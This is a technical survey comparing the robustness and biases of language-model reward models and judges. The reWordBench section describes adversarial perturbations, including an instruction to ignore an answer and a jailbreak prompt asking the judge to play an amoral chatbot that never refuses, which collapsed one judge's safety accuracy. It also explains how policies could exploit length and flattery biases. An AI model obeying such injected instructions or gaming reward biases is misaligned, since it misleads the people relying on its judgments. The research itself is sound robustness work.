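| Original | Training and new | 100% | 100% |
| Paraphrased | Training | 100% | 2.2% |
| Paraphrased | New | 100% | 1.9% |

The figures are averages over four base models and three seeds. An accuracy of 2% is far below chance, so the implicit reward was consistently higher for the paraphrased disagreement. Changing the learning rate or β gave similar results.

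The classifier's success was largely predictable from the base models. Before any reward training, Razin and colleagues computed the widest-margin vector from the representations of the training answers. This vector ranked all the paraphrased pairs correctly with the instruction-tuned base models and about 97% with the others.

The implicit reward may have failed so badly partly because of the sentences chosen. Two of the four rejected training answers begin with "My judgement", and both paraphrased agreements begin with "My response". A reward that had learned to penalize "My" as a first word would penalize the paraphrased agreements too. It would still be relying on tokens rather than meaning, but other paraphrases might give an accuracy closer to 50%. The larger chat experiment is a better guide to ordinary use because its answers are varied, and there the implicit reward still ranked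 60.2% of the reworded pairs correctly.

The theory has other limits. Real training also changes the hidden representations, which adds terms to the formulas that depend on the network's architecture and are hard to interpret. The larger experiments suggest that these terms do not cancel the effect, but those experiments used at most 2,000 training pairs, while some released classifiers were trained on millions. Training on that much data would expose an implicit reward to many more ways of expressing the same thing, which might narrow the gap. The theory also does not explain why the implicit reward did better on maths and code after chat training.

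### Does the implicit reward suffer because the model must also write?

Another explanation, which predates this work, is that an implicit reward model may have to learn to solve problems before it can check them. The model is also a policy, so raising the reward it gives a correct answer means raising the probability that it writes that answer. Solving a hard problem is usually more difficult than checking a solution, so if this explanation were right, a classifier would have the easier task.

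Razin and colleagues show that the premise is wrong. If we multiply the reference model's probability of every correct answer by e^(δ/β) and rescale all the probabilities to sum to one, every correct answer has an implicit reward exactly δ higher than every incorrect one, so the new model is a perfect checker. But its total probability of writing a correct answer grows by at most a factor of e^(δ/β), which is about 148 when β = 0.1 and δ = 0.5. If the reference model wrote a correct answer once in a billion attempts, the new model would do so at most about 148 times in a billion.

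They then tried a task where finding a solution is believed to be much harder than checking one. A Hamiltonian cycle is a route through a graph that visits every point exactly once and returns to its start. Each prompt described a graph with ten points, the chosen answer gave a valid cycle, and the rejected answer listed the points in an order that did not form one. A classifier and an implicit reward model built from Pythia-1B, a small language model, were trained on 1,000 examples. On new graphs, the classifier ranked 98.0% of the pairs correctly and the implicit reward model 99.3%. When the implicit reward model had to write cycles itself, it produced no valid ones, even for the graphs it had trained on.

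This shows that a model can check responses accurately with its implicit reward even if it can't generate correct ones. However, the experiment covers only one artificial task and one small model, and it measures only ranking accuracy. Razin and colleagues accept that the difference in difficulty between checking and generating may still help explain why policies trained with DPO do worse than policies trained against a separate reward model.

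They also tested whether two smaller differences between the designs explained the gap. A classifier uses the representation of the complete answer, whereas the implicit reward depends on the representations at every intermediate token and subtracts the reference model's log probability. The gap remained when they trained classifiers on all the intermediate representations, and when they removed the reference model from the implicit reward.

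### Where the "Yes" model falls

The comparison includes one generative reward model, whose reward is the probability of the token "Yes". This token is the same for every answer, and the model reads the whole answer before giving the probability. Razin and colleagues also derive how a training step changes this model's reward for a new answer. They find that the change depends on the answer mainly through its hidden representation, as in the classifier.

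Consistent with this, the "Yes" model ranked every paraphrase in the agreement task correctly, and in the chat and maths experiments it was more robust to rewording than the implicit reward. Sensitivity to wording therefore comes from using the probability of the answer's own tokens as the reward, not from using token probabilities in general.

This part of the comparison is not perfectly matched, because the "Yes" model had the same base models and data but a different loss. That loss raises the probability of "Yes" after the chosen answer and of "No" after the rejected one, instead of comparing the two. The model also wrote nothing before its verdict. It is unknown how a generative reward model that writes a check first, or a model that scores steps, would do in the same experiment.

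### The earlier evidence from 2024

The gap was known before this explanation. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers and DPO models from Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B on three preference datasets, one at a time. They tested each reward model on new pairs from its training dataset and on five other datasets. The classifier was more accurate in 52% of the comparisons on the training dataset, practically a draw, and in over 90% of those on the other datasets. They report that the implicit reward's accuracy dropped by 3% on average and by 7% at most.

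They also tested two kinds of shift separately. In one test, they trained the reward models on summaries of Reddit posts and then had them rank summaries of news articles, so the prompts changed. In the other, the prompts came from the same source as in training, but a Llama model wrote the answers and GPT-4 labelled the preferences. The classifier was more accurate in both tests.

Razin and colleagues found instead that the implicit reward did better on new domains after chat training, but their tests were different. Lin and colleagues used only chat, web questions and summaries, and left code and reasoning to future work, so their shifts changed the source of the text more than the skill the reward model has to judge. Their results support the classifier's advantage on new sources of general text, but not on every new subject.

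On familiar data, the two designs also tied in the earlier work but differed by 10.6 points in the later chat experiment. Lin and colleagues trained the DPO models for two epochs and the classifiers for one, with separately chosen learning rates, while Razin and colleagues gave both designs the same schedule. Separate tuning may be fairer to each design, but it makes the comparison less strictly matched. Neither paper establishes which difference in set-up explains the result.

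Lin and colleagues also tested whether the gap affects training. They had a DPO-trained Gemma-2B policy write new answers, used a reward model to rank them, and trained the policy again on those rankings. The policy's initial win rate was 10.1% on AlpacaEval, a chat benchmark that compares a policy's answers with GPT-4's. After two rounds, it reached 13.9% with the classifier's rankings and 11.1% with the implicit reward's. This evidence is limited to one policy and one training set, but it agrees with the ranking results.

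### Scoring steps or whole answers

Razin and colleagues scored only complete answers. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared step scores with whole-answer scores, each in classifier and generative form. Within each comparison, all four designs used the same base model. The paper did not include an implicit reward.

The process classifier scores a solution by its lowest step score. The generative outcome model writes a check of the solution before answering "Yes" or "No". The generative process model writes a verdict on each step, stops at the first error and then gives a final "Yes" or "No". Each generative model's score is its probability of "Yes", averaged over 10 or 16 written checks.

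Lee and colleagues tested the designs in two settings. In the maths setting, reward models trained on PRM800K, whose step labels come from people, picked the best of 16 solutions to each problem from GSM8K and MATH. In the second, reward models trained on 84,098 solutions to multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects, including law, biology, history and maths, picked solutions to new questions in the same subjects. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model labelled the steps in the training solutions for this setting.

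| Design | Maths | 14 subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-answer classifier | Worst | Level with the process classifier |
| Process classifier | Better than the whole-answer classifier | Level with the whole-answer classifier |
| Generative outcome model | Best, by a small margin | Best |
| Generative process model | Close second | Worst |

In maths, the results match the usual view that step scores help a classifier. With the smallest base model, the whole-answer classifier did worse than a majority vote among the 16 solutions. Across 14 subjects, the process classifier lost its advantage and the generative process model fell from second place to last. The same pattern appeared in reward models built on three base models.

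The reward models in the 14-subject experiment were trained on every subject they were tested on, so the experiment does not test domain shift. The two settings also differed in more than subject. Humans made the step labels in the first setting. In the second, the step labels were machine-made, while the labels for whole answers came from an answer key. The process models there therefore learned from noisier labels than the outcome models did.

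The generative models were also trained on checks written by QwQ-32B, a larger reasoning model, while the classifiers were not. The generative models' lead may therefore come partly from QwQ-32B's reasoning rather than from the generative form. Scoring is also far slower, at 0.057 seconds per solution for the generative outcome model against 0.0005 for either classifier.

### Why step scores did worse across many subjects

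Lee and colleagues give several reasons, the first of which is solution length. If a reward model approves a solution only when it approves every step, each additional step is another chance to reject a correct solution by mistake. For example, if the model approves each correct step 98% of the time and its errors are independent, it approves a correct 10-step solution 82% of the time and a correct 30-step solution only 55% of the time.

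Their theorem expresses this for scores that multiply the step probabilities. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so the errors in the logarithms add up. If the errors at different steps do not cancel too strongly, the expected squared error over T steps is at least

$$(\sigma^2-2k\rho)\,T$$

Here σ² is the average variance of the error at a step, k is the distance in steps beyond which errors are uncorrelated, and ρ limits how strongly nearby errors can cancel. The bound grows in proportion to the number of steps when σ² exceeds 2kρ.

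The matching theorem for outcome models puts a limit on their error that does not depend on solution length. But the proof assumes such a limit for the random part of the error, so it assumes most of what it concludes. Outcome models could still get worse on long solutions in practice, and whether they do has to be measured. In the 14-subject experiment, accuracy did fall considerably more with length for both process models than for the outcome models.

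Lee and colleagues also compared the subjects. For each, they measured how much a reward model improved on majority voting. They correlated that gain with the average number of steps and with the mismatch in length between training and test solutions, which is relevant to another of their explanations.

| Design | Correlation of gain with number of steps | Correlation of gain with length mismatch |
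|---|---|---|
| Whole-answer classifier | 0.316 | 0.345 |
| Process classifier | −0.058 | 0.048 |
| Generative outcome model | 0.399 | 0.082 |
| Generative process model | −0.608 | −0.625 |

With 14 subjects, a correlation must be at least about 0.53 in magnitude to be statistically significant at the 5% level. Only the two correlations for the generative process model are that large. For the process classifier, length and gain are practically uncorrelated, so length alone is a weak explanation of why it lost its advantage.

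Label noise is a better candidate explanation there. When Lee and colleagues randomly flipped some of the human step labels in PRM800K, the process classifier became much less accurate. The generative process model was more robust to the flipped labels, so its fall to last place needs another explanation.

A proposed explanation for the generative process model's results is the way its training data were filtered. QwQ-32B's written checks entered the training set only if they agreed with the existing labels. The outcome model's checks had a single verdict to match, while the process model's had to match at every step up to the first error, which long solutions rarely did. The process model's remaining training examples were therefore much shorter than the test solutions. The distance between the length distributions of the training and test sets was 3.08 for the generative process model,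 compared with 0.53 for the generative outcome model and 0.20 for the unfiltered data.

The strong correlation in the table fits this account. Lee and colleagues tried to confirm it by improving the step labels with Gemini 2.0 Flash and, separately, by relaxing the filter. More examples passed the filter, but the distance hardly shrank and the model did not improve. Because the supposed cause barely changed, the experiment could not show whether removing it would help. If the account is right, the weakness comes from the training procedure, and a generative process model trained on enough long examples might not have it.

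Process models also struggle with solutions that contain a mistake and recover from it. Such solutions made up 15.3% of ProcessBench, a maths benchmark with human step labels. Process models usually learn that everything after the first error is wrong, and in this test they often rejected solutions whose final answer was right. Using a base model with 7 billion parameters instead of 1.5 billion made the process models worse on these solutions and the outcome models better.

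Rejecting a recovered solution is a mistake when the goal is to pick the right finished answer, but someone who wants to reward sound reasoning at every step may prefer the process model to reject it. The outcome models' tolerance of such solutions is somewhat surprising, because in the maths setting Lee and colleagues had labelled a solution as correct only if all its steps were correct.

The reward models trained on the 14 subjects were also tested on other examinations. On GPQA-Diamond, which contains graduate-level science questions, the generative outcome model was again the best. On medical and legal examinations, both generative models clearly beat both classifiers. The generative process model, which had come last on the 14 subjects, matched the generative outcome model on solutions by one policy and trailed it on solutions by the other. Health and law were among the training subjects,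 so the medical and legal tests mainly changed the examination, with only a mild domain shift.

Lee and colleagues link the generative models' lead on these exams to how much data each design needs. When they trained a separate reward model for each of the 14 subjects, both types of classifier did much worse than classifiers trained on all subjects together, while the generative models lost little and improved in some subjects.

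## Do small changes of wording or layout mislead released models of every kind?

Razin and colleagues tested rewording on reward models they had trained themselves. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) tested whether it also misleads released models. They altered RewardBench's preference pairs in 28 ways that should not affect which answer is better, then measured how far ranking accuracy fell.

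The test covered seven classifiers and three generative reward models from the top of the RewardBench leaderboard in December 2024, plus GPT-4o as a prompted judge. The three generative models compare both answers in one prompt. The test included no implicit or process reward models. For implicit rewards, the best evidence on rewording is still the matched comparison, where they did worse than classifiers. The evidence on process reward models comes from separate maths tests.

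### What the test changes and what it measures

Nine of the changes use fixed templates. For example, one puts quotation marks around the prompt and both answers, one appends a random web address, and one places the chosen answer before the prompt with an instruction to ignore it. Ten imitate natural noise, such as paraphrases, typos, and letters from other alphabets that look like Latin ones. The other nine apply only to code, maths or safety. They include code comments, different layouts for the final maths answer, and jailbreak prompts, which are meant to make a model break its safety rules.

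Ideally, a reward model would give an answer and its reworded version the same score. But few changes leave quality exactly the same. Ten quotation marks on each side of an answer preserve its meaning but look odd, so a lower score could be justified. If both answers get the quotation marks, however, the better one should still win. Wu and colleagues therefore test whether the ranking stays the same:

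$$\mathbb{1}[r(x,y^{+})>r(x,y^{-})]=\mathbb{1}[r(\tilde x,\tilde y^{+})>r(\tilde x,\tilde y^{-})]$$

The tilde marks the altered text, and 𝟙 is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

This test misses some instability. Wu and colleagues found that some changes hardly affected the ranking but shifted the raw rewards a lot, which could disturb reinforcement learning. The drop in accuracy is also a net figure. If a change turns the model's ranking from right to wrong on 10% of the pairs and from wrong to right on another 4%, accuracy falls by only 6 points, although 14% of the preferences have flipped.

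### Similar drops in classifiers and generative models

The table shows how many percentage points of ranking accuracy each model lost under four of the changes. The change in the last column adds the comment "bad" to every line of the correct code and "good" to every line of the faulty code.

| Model | Kind | Paraphrase | Look-alike letters | Swapped maths layout | Misleading comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
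| GRM 3B | Classifier | 14.4 | 36.3 | 13.0 | 86.0 |
| GRM 8B | Classifier | 12.0 | 39.0 | 5.8 | 63.4 |
| Skywork-Reward 8B | Classifier | 15.6 | 31.7 | 22.6 | 70.7 |
| URM 8B | Classifier | 11.1 | 24.8 | 7.6 | 71.3 |
| QRM 8B | Classifier | 9.7 | 19.8 | 2.5 | 51.8 |
| InternLM2 20B | Classifier | 7.9 | 34.9 | −0.9 | 40.2 |
| Skywork-Reward 27B | Classifier | 14.5 | 20.4 | 19.5 | 40.9 |
| Skywork-Critic 8B | Generative | 11.3 | 32.6 | 14.8 | 76.2 |
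| Skywork-Critic 70B | Generative | 9.8 | 32.4 | 14.8 | 56.7 |
| Self-taught evaluator 70B | Generative | 14.9 | 31.8 | 5.4 | 34.8 |
| GPT-4o | LLM judge | 7 | 9 | 19 | 30 |

Under paraphrasing, the classifiers lost 12.2 points on average and the three trained generative models lost 12.0. Size also made little difference. The 70-billion-parameter Skywork-Critic lost almost as much as the 8-billion version under three of the four changes. QRM's drops were small partly because it ranked only 55.3% of the original maths pairs correctly.

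No model lost more than 2.3 points from quotation marks, extra spaces around punctuation, or random web addresses or user names. When the chosen answer appeared before the prompt with an instruction to ignore it, the classifiers lost 20.1 points on average and the trained generative models lost 10.5. Two of those three generative models have 70 billion parameters, so the gap may come from size or training data rather than the kind of model.

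Skywork's two 8-billion-parameter models are the closest to a matched comparison because both start from Llama 3.1 8B, though their training may differ in ways besides the design. With the "ignore" instruction, the classifier lost 9.0 points and the generative model lost 12.6, the opposite order from the averages. Under paraphrasing, the classifier lost more.

This is released-model evidence under the grades described earlier. Five of the seven classifiers and all three trained generative models are built on Llama, so a weakness in Llama could explain some of the agreement, but not all of it, because the classifiers based on InternLM2 and Gemma also lost 7.9 and 14.5 points under paraphrasing.

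Models of the same kind sometimes differed more from each other than the kinds did. When a jailbreak prompt asked the model to play an amoral chatbot that never refuses, the Self-taught evaluator's accuracy on safety pairs fell from 90.6% to 8.2%, while the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Critic's rose from 91.4% to 95.9%. The Self-taught evaluator may have treated the prompt as an instruction about which answer to prefer, rather than as text to judge.

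### Layout as a clue to the right answer

In RewardBench's maths pairs, the chosen answer always puts its result in a LaTeX box, while the rejected one puts it under an "Answer" heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two layouts, the 8-billion-parameter Skywork classifier's accuracy fell from 95.3% to 72.7%, which means it had relied partly on layout. It must also use other information, because 72.7% is still well above chance. The swap turns a helpful clue into a misleading one, so without any layout clue its accuracy would probably lie between the two figures. InternLM2's accuracy stayed at about 94%, so not every classifier depends on this clue.

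The classifier with the highest original accuracy lost first place under 18 of the 28 changes. But the four best classifiers started within one point of each other (91.2% to 92.2%), so even a small shift in accuracy could reorder them. A lead that small on the original benchmark is weak evidence of which reward model will do best on reworded answers.

Some of the lost accuracy may reflect real changes in meaning. Wu and colleagues checked samples of the altered text by hand but could not guarantee that every paraphrase kept its meaning. In their example, five rounds of translation into Spanish and back turned the request "Name two animal species" into the statement "It names two animal species". Replacing letters with look-alikes is a cleaner test because people can hardly see the difference, and it lowered every trained model's accuracy by about 20 points or more.

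Rewording also misleads newer general-purpose models, at least when they judge recorded behaviour against an instruction. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) rewrote the instructions without changing their meaning. When the rewrite changed the perspective, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama 4 Scout switched between "failure" and "success" on more than half of the recordings. Dedicated reward models were much more stable, so training for the task may help.

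### A penalty for scoring paraphrases differently

To make a classifier more robust, Wu and colleagues paraphrased the answers in its training data and penalized differences in score between each answer and its paraphrase:

$$\mathcal{L}=\big(r(x,y)-s\big)^2+\alpha\,\big(r(x,y)-r(x,\tilde y)\big)^2$$

The first term trains the classifier to predict the rating s in the training data. The second is the penalty, whose strength α is normally 10. If the classifier gives an answer 3.0 and its paraphrase 2.6, the penalty is 10 × 0.4² = 1.6, which adds as much to the loss as missing the rating by about 1.3. For comparison, they also trained a classifier that used the paraphrases only as additional examples with the same ratings. The figures below are averages over the changes.

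| Part of RewardBench | Training | Original accuracy | Accuracy after changes | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Standard | 93.6% | 78.3% | 15.3 |
| Chat | Extra examples | 93.0% | 80.8% | 12.2 |
| Chat | Penalty | 90.5% | 82.6% | 7.9 |
| Chat Hard | Standard | 70.6% | 54.1% | 16.6 |
| Chat Hard | Extra examples | 67.5% | 54.6% | 12.9 |
| Chat Hard | Penalty | 66.4% | 57.7% | 8.7 |
| Safety | Standard | 84.6% | 75.3% | 9.2 |
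| Safety | Extra examples | 79.8% | 72.6% | 7.2 |
| Safety | Penalty | 78.9% | 73.1% | 5.8 |
| Reasoning | Standard | 86.6% | 65.9% | 20.7 |
| Reasoning | Extra examples | 85.2% | 67.0% | 18.2 |
| Reasoning | Penalty | 84.9% | 69.1% | 15.8 |

The penalty reduces the drop in accuracy everywhere, but partly by lowering accuracy on the original pairs. In Chat Hard, which contains chat pairs with subtle differences, the drop shrinks by 7.9 points because original accuracy falls by 4.2 points and accuracy after the changes rises by 3.6. In Safety, the classifier gets worse on both the original and the altered pairs, so the smaller drop is not an improvement. Wu and colleagues suggest that this decline occurs because the training data contain no explicit safety examples. They also consider the altered pairs a better guide to real use, because reward models may have overfitted to the original benchmark.

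Training on paraphrases also helped with changes very unlike paraphrasing. When the chosen answer appeared before the prompt with an instruction to ignore it, the standard classifier's accuracy fell from 85.5% to 28.2%. With paraphrase training, accuracy fell from 82.6% to 65.8% at α = 10 and from 80.2% to 72.0% at α = 20. In Chat Hard, however, the training barely reduced the drop caused by paraphrasing, from 6.6 to 6.4 points.

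The more robust classifier also chose somewhat better answers. When Wu and colleagues used it to select answers or training examples for a policy, LLM judges preferred the results to those of the standard classifier in up to 59% of comparisons. Among answers of nearly equal length, its win rate was 52% to 58% with a Llama judge and 47% to 54% with a Qwen judge. These length-matched samples had only 100 to 250 pairs, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

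Other repairs suggest that reward models can become more robust without losing ordinary accuracy. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) trained on answers that a language model had made better or worse in one respect, and on pairs attached to an unrelated question, where neither answer should win. They chose these over paraphrases, which they argue can accidentally change an answer's content. On their own reproduction of reWordBench, this raised a pairwise model's accuracy from 60.0% to 67.9%. Its RewardBench accuracy also rose, from 80.6% to about 85%, so the gap between the two shrank only from about 21 points to 17. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2026) searches for variants that a reward model scores inconsistently and trains the model on them, and also reports better robustness without a loss on familiar data.

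### The order of the two answers

Pairwise judges face a change of layout that classifiers don't, namely which answer comes first.

The simplest way to measure order bias is to ask for each verdict twice, swapping the answers the second time, and count how often the two verdicts disagree on which answer is better. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) did this with 1,120 pairs and found that the verdicts disagreed on 76.2% of pairs for Llama 3 8B, 44.4% for Qwen3 4B and 25.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

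Another measure is the difference in accuracy between the original and reversed answer orders, which *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) uses for image judges. It works only if most of the better answers are in the same position. If half of them come first, a judge that always picks the first answer gets 50% in both orders and seems unbiased.

*The Format is the Filter* (2026) separates the preference for an answer, q, from the preference for a position, b. Verdicts run from +2 (the first answer is much better) to −2 (the second is much better). Swapping the answers reverses the sign of q but not of b, so

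$$q=\frac{v_{\text{original}}-v_{\text{swapped}}}{2},\qquad b=\frac{v_{\text{original}}+v_{\text{swapped}}}{2}$$

If the verdicts are +2 and 0, q and b are both 1. The formula is less reliable near the ends of the scale. A judge with q = 2 and b = 1 should return +3 and −1, but the scale stops at +2, so the judge returns +2 and −1 and the formula gives q = 1.5 and b = 0.5.

Training a model as a judge doesn't necessarily remove order bias. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested the generative reward model RRM-7B on instruction-following pairs. Its accuracy was 75.8% with the responses in one order and 29.6% with them reversed, so it ranked at most 29.6% of the pairs correctly in both orders. For two versions of another trained model, RM-R1-7B, accuracy changed by about 9 to 12 points between orders on similar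 tests.

The direction of position bias also varies. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 gave order-dependent verdicts on 908 pairs of summaries. It favored the second position both times on 794 of these pairs and the first position both times on one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave order-dependent verdicts on 142 pairs and was less one-sided. GPT-4o-mini usually favored the second position in that paper, but in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) it favored the first on 21 of 29 questions. A correction that assumes a fixed direction for each judge could therefore worsen the bias on a new task. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that the bias is strongest when the answers are close in quality.

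Order can also matter very little. In *Auditing Pairwise Equivalence Judgments* (2026), a judge decided whether two research hypotheses were equivalent, and swapping their order changed only 5 of 180 decisions.

### What averaging both orders can and cannot do

Averaging a judge's verdicts over both orders of the two responses cancels a constant preference for one position, but it can't recover a preference between the responses if the judge has none. *Think Before You Score* (2026) points out that a pair whose verdict depends on order always contributes exactly 50% to average accuracy.

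Suppose one judge is right in both orders on 60% of the pairs and wrong in both on the rest. Another is right in both orders on 20% and picks the same position in both orders on the other 80%. Both have an average accuracy of 60%, although the second judge's verdict changes with the order on most pairs. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) therefore reports order-sensitive pairs separately. *ConsistRM* (2026) uses a stricter rule that counts a verdict as correct only if it is right in both orders. Under this rule, the two judges would score 60% and 20%.

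Judging each pair of answers in both orders also doubles the number of comparisons. For 16 answers, that means 240 comparisons instead of 120, while scoring each answer separately takes 16 evaluations. Using both orders can add little accuracy when a method already combines many comparisons. In *Joint Consistency* (2026), final accuracy was 97.1% with both orders and 96.8% with one.

A judge with no order bias can still have other biases, so *DIAL* (2026) treats correcting for order and matching human preferences as separate problems. Some effects of order remain even when a judge evaluates one answer at a time. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that reordering the criteria in a rubric changed the top-ranked answer on 15% to 41% of prompts. Even GPT-OSS-120B, the judge with the lowest overall bias, changed its top choice on 21% to 38% of prompts.

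## Do all four kinds favour long, confident and agreeable answers?

Rewording an answer can raise or lower its reward, but some features shift the reward mostly in one direction. If padding or flattery usually raises the reward, a policy can learn to pad and flatter. Researchers have focused most on length, expressed confidence, agreement with the user and style, which covers both layout and the writing patterns typical of particular language models.

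### Separating a preference from an unstable verdict

*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes biases from errors. A reward model makes an error when it misjudges quality, for example by accepting 7 as the square root of 36. It has a bias when a feature unrelated to the task systematically shifts its verdicts on answers of equal quality, for example if it accepts 7 only when the answer begins with "Undoubtedly".

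Their benchmark, JudgeBiasBench, starts from pairs of answers that people have ranked. To test features of the text itself, Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrites each pair so that the worse answer has the feature and the better answer lacks it. Gemini 2.5 Pro then ranks the rewritten pair, and Zhou and colleagues keep the pair only if the better answer still wins. Their main measure is the share of originally correct verdicts that become wrong:

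$$\text{bias sensitivity}=\frac{\text{verdicts right before and wrong after}}{\text{verdicts right before}}$$

This share also includes plain inconsistency. A reward model that is unaffected by flattery may still change some verdicts because the rewriting altered other words. In that case, roughly as many verdicts should change from wrong to right as from right to wrong.

| Model | Kind | Pairs | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Accuracy lost |
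|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | LLM judge | 4,504 | 1,087 | 118 | 21.5 points |
| Auto-J 13B | Generative | 4,504 | 1,149 | 201 | 21.0 points |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | LLM judge | 4,504 | 384 | 291 | 2.1 points |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 Llama 8B | Classifier | 3,004 | 288 | 243 | 1.5 points |

For GPT-3.5 Turbo and Auto-J, verdicts changed for the worse far more often than for the better, which indicates a bias. For the Skywork classifier, the difference is only 45 verdicts and could be due to chance. The totals combine all the features, so they can hide a bias towards any one of them. The check by Gemini 2.5 Pro may also hide some bias, because it removes pairs that became hard to rank and could leave the rewritten pairs easier than the originals.

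The table below covers four of the features. Each cell gives the average bias sensitivity of the models in that group, with the lowest and highest values in brackets.

| Group | Length | Confidence | Agreement or flattery | Attractive formatting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 LLM judges | 31.5% (11.2–66.0) | 16.2% (5.9–35.3) | 19.7% (8.1–39.7) | 24.5% (12.2–42.2) |
| 4 trained generative models | 52.0% (23.9–73.8) | 46.0% (26.3–68.4) | 41.1% (30.0–50.3) | 49.7% (35.9–61.9) |
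| 7 classifiers | 24.6% (12.5–38.2) | 17.6% (6.3–28.1) | 16.2% (10.5–20.5) | 36.2% (20.4–50.2) |

The trained generative models did worst, but three of the four date from 2023 or 2024, so their age may matter more than their design. The benchmark tests Qwen3-8B both as a prompted judge and as the base of a Skywork classifier. The prompted judge lost 41.2% of its correct verdicts to length, 17.7% to confidence and 26.9% to flattery, while the classifier lost 12.5%, 7.0% and 10.5%. The classifier was also trained on a very large preference dataset, so its design may not be the reason for the difference. Classifiers that share a base model, Llama 3.1 8B, also differ from one another, losing between 15.5% and 38.2% of their correct verdicts to length.

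### When a longer answer deserves a higher reward

Longer answers can deserve higher rewards, since a complete answer is usually longer than one that breaks off. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tests the effects of completeness and filler separately. In its truncation pairs, the longer answer is the complete one, and the judges preferred it 88% to 100% of the time. In its expansion pairs, the longer answer only adds filler, yet three judges, one of them a Llama model, favoured it, with bias scores of +0.24 to +0.44. GPT-4o was almost neutral at −0.04, and Claude slightly preferred the shorter answer at −0.12.

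In early work on classifiers, *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) found a strong correlation between reward and length across 4,000 answers, using a reward model trained on helpfulness and harmlessness data. Some of the long answers may have been better, so the correlation does not separate a preference for length from a preference for quality.

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) held correctness fixed instead. It tested five classifiers: an older one based on the small language model DeBERTa, three Skywork-Reward-V2 models and one from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI). For each GSM8K problem, a Llama model wrote an incorrect solution, a concise correct one and a verbose correct one, which averaged 184, 171 and 477 words respectively. A classifier without length bias should prefer the correct solution to the incorrect one equally often, whether the correct one is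 concise or verbose.

All five classifiers had a statistically significant length bias, but its direction differed. DeBERTa ranked concise correct solutions above the incorrect solution no more often than chance, but it usually ranked verbose correct solutions above it. Several of the newer classifiers had the opposite bias and did worse when the correct solution was verbose. Fein and colleagues attribute this to training data that developers had curated to remove the preference for long answers.

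For Skywork-Llama-8B, one of these newer classifiers, the plain correlation between reward and length is misleading. On RewardBench 2, that correlation is 0.267, but the model penalizes verbosity when correctness is held fixed. A length penalty based on the correlation would therefore worsen its bias against verbose answers.

### Removing a direction from the representation

Fein and colleagues correct a classifier without retraining it. They collect the hidden representations of texts that have the feature and of matching texts that lack it, and subtract one average from the other. The result, scaled to length one, is a direction p that they call a probe. For length, the texts are verbose and concise correct solutions. The correction removes a representation's component along that direction before the classifier computes the reward:

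$$h_{\text{new}}=h-\alpha\,\langle p,h\rangle\,p$$

With strength α = 1, the component disappears completely. For a linear classifier with vector u, the reward becomes

$$r_{\text{new}}=\langle u,h\rangle-\alpha\,\langle p,h\rangle\langle u,p\rangle$$

Suppose u is (1, 0.5) and the verbosity direction p is (0, 1). A concise solution has the representation (2, 1) and a verbose version has (2, 3), so their rewards are 2.5 and 3.5. After the correction, both rewards are 2. If the second entry of u were −0.5, the classifier would penalize verbosity, and the same correction would again make the rewards equal. The method therefore works on a bias in either direction.

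The correction reduced the length gaps on GSM8K without lowering accuracy. On RewardBench 2, which the probe's training data did not cover, DeBERTa's correlation between reward and length fell from 0.611 to 0.067. The classifiers' average accuracy on that benchmark fell from 70.1% to 69.3%.

Fein and colleagues also had each classifier pick the best of 64 answers. On GSM8K, the share of correct picks rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. On AlpacaEval's open-ended prompts, the average size of the correlation between reward and length within a prompt fell from 0.10 to 0.04. They built a new probe from similar prompts for the AlpacaEval test, so it doesn't show that a probe built on maths transfers to open-ended writing.

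The classifiers also had their own order bias. When a text listed several options, the reward depended on the position of the correct one, with deviations of 2% to 28%. The correction significantly reduced these deviations for three of the five classifiers.

### Length in judges, implicit rewards and process models

Newer LLM judges still have length biases. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) tested five LLM judges from 2026 by changing the better answer, and found a verbosity bias in all five, while position bias had almost disappeared. A verbosity bias can be for or against long answers, so this result does not mean that all five reward padding.

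For the implicit reward, length enters through the formula itself. The reward is a sum with one term per token, so an answer with T tokens and an average log ratio of m gets

$$r(x,y)=\beta\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}=\beta\,T\,m$$

The reward is the average token's contribution, βm, multiplied by the number of tokens. If β is 0.1 and m is 0.05, an answer of 20 tokens gets 0.1 and one of 60 tokens gets 0.3. If m is −0.05 instead, the rewards are −0.1 and −0.3, so the longer answer scores lower.

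The likely sign of m depends on which model generated the answer. If it was the trained policy, the expected log ratio at each token is the KL divergence between its predictions and the reference model's, which is never negative, so the implicit reward tends to rise with length. If it was the reference model, the expected log ratio is never positive, so the reward tends to fall with length. For answers from a third model, which are common in benchmarks, the reward can rise or fall with length.

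Dividing the sum by the number of tokens removes this multiplication. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues, 2026) uses this version of DPO and cites earlier work in which it reduced length bias. Averaging can't remove a preference that comes from the data, because training can still raise the probability of words typical of long answers. The averaged reward also differs from the one Rafailov and colleagues derived from the RLHF objective.

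For process reward models, adding steps can raise or lower a solution's score, depending on the rule that combines the step scores. This effect is separate from any effect of the length of each step.

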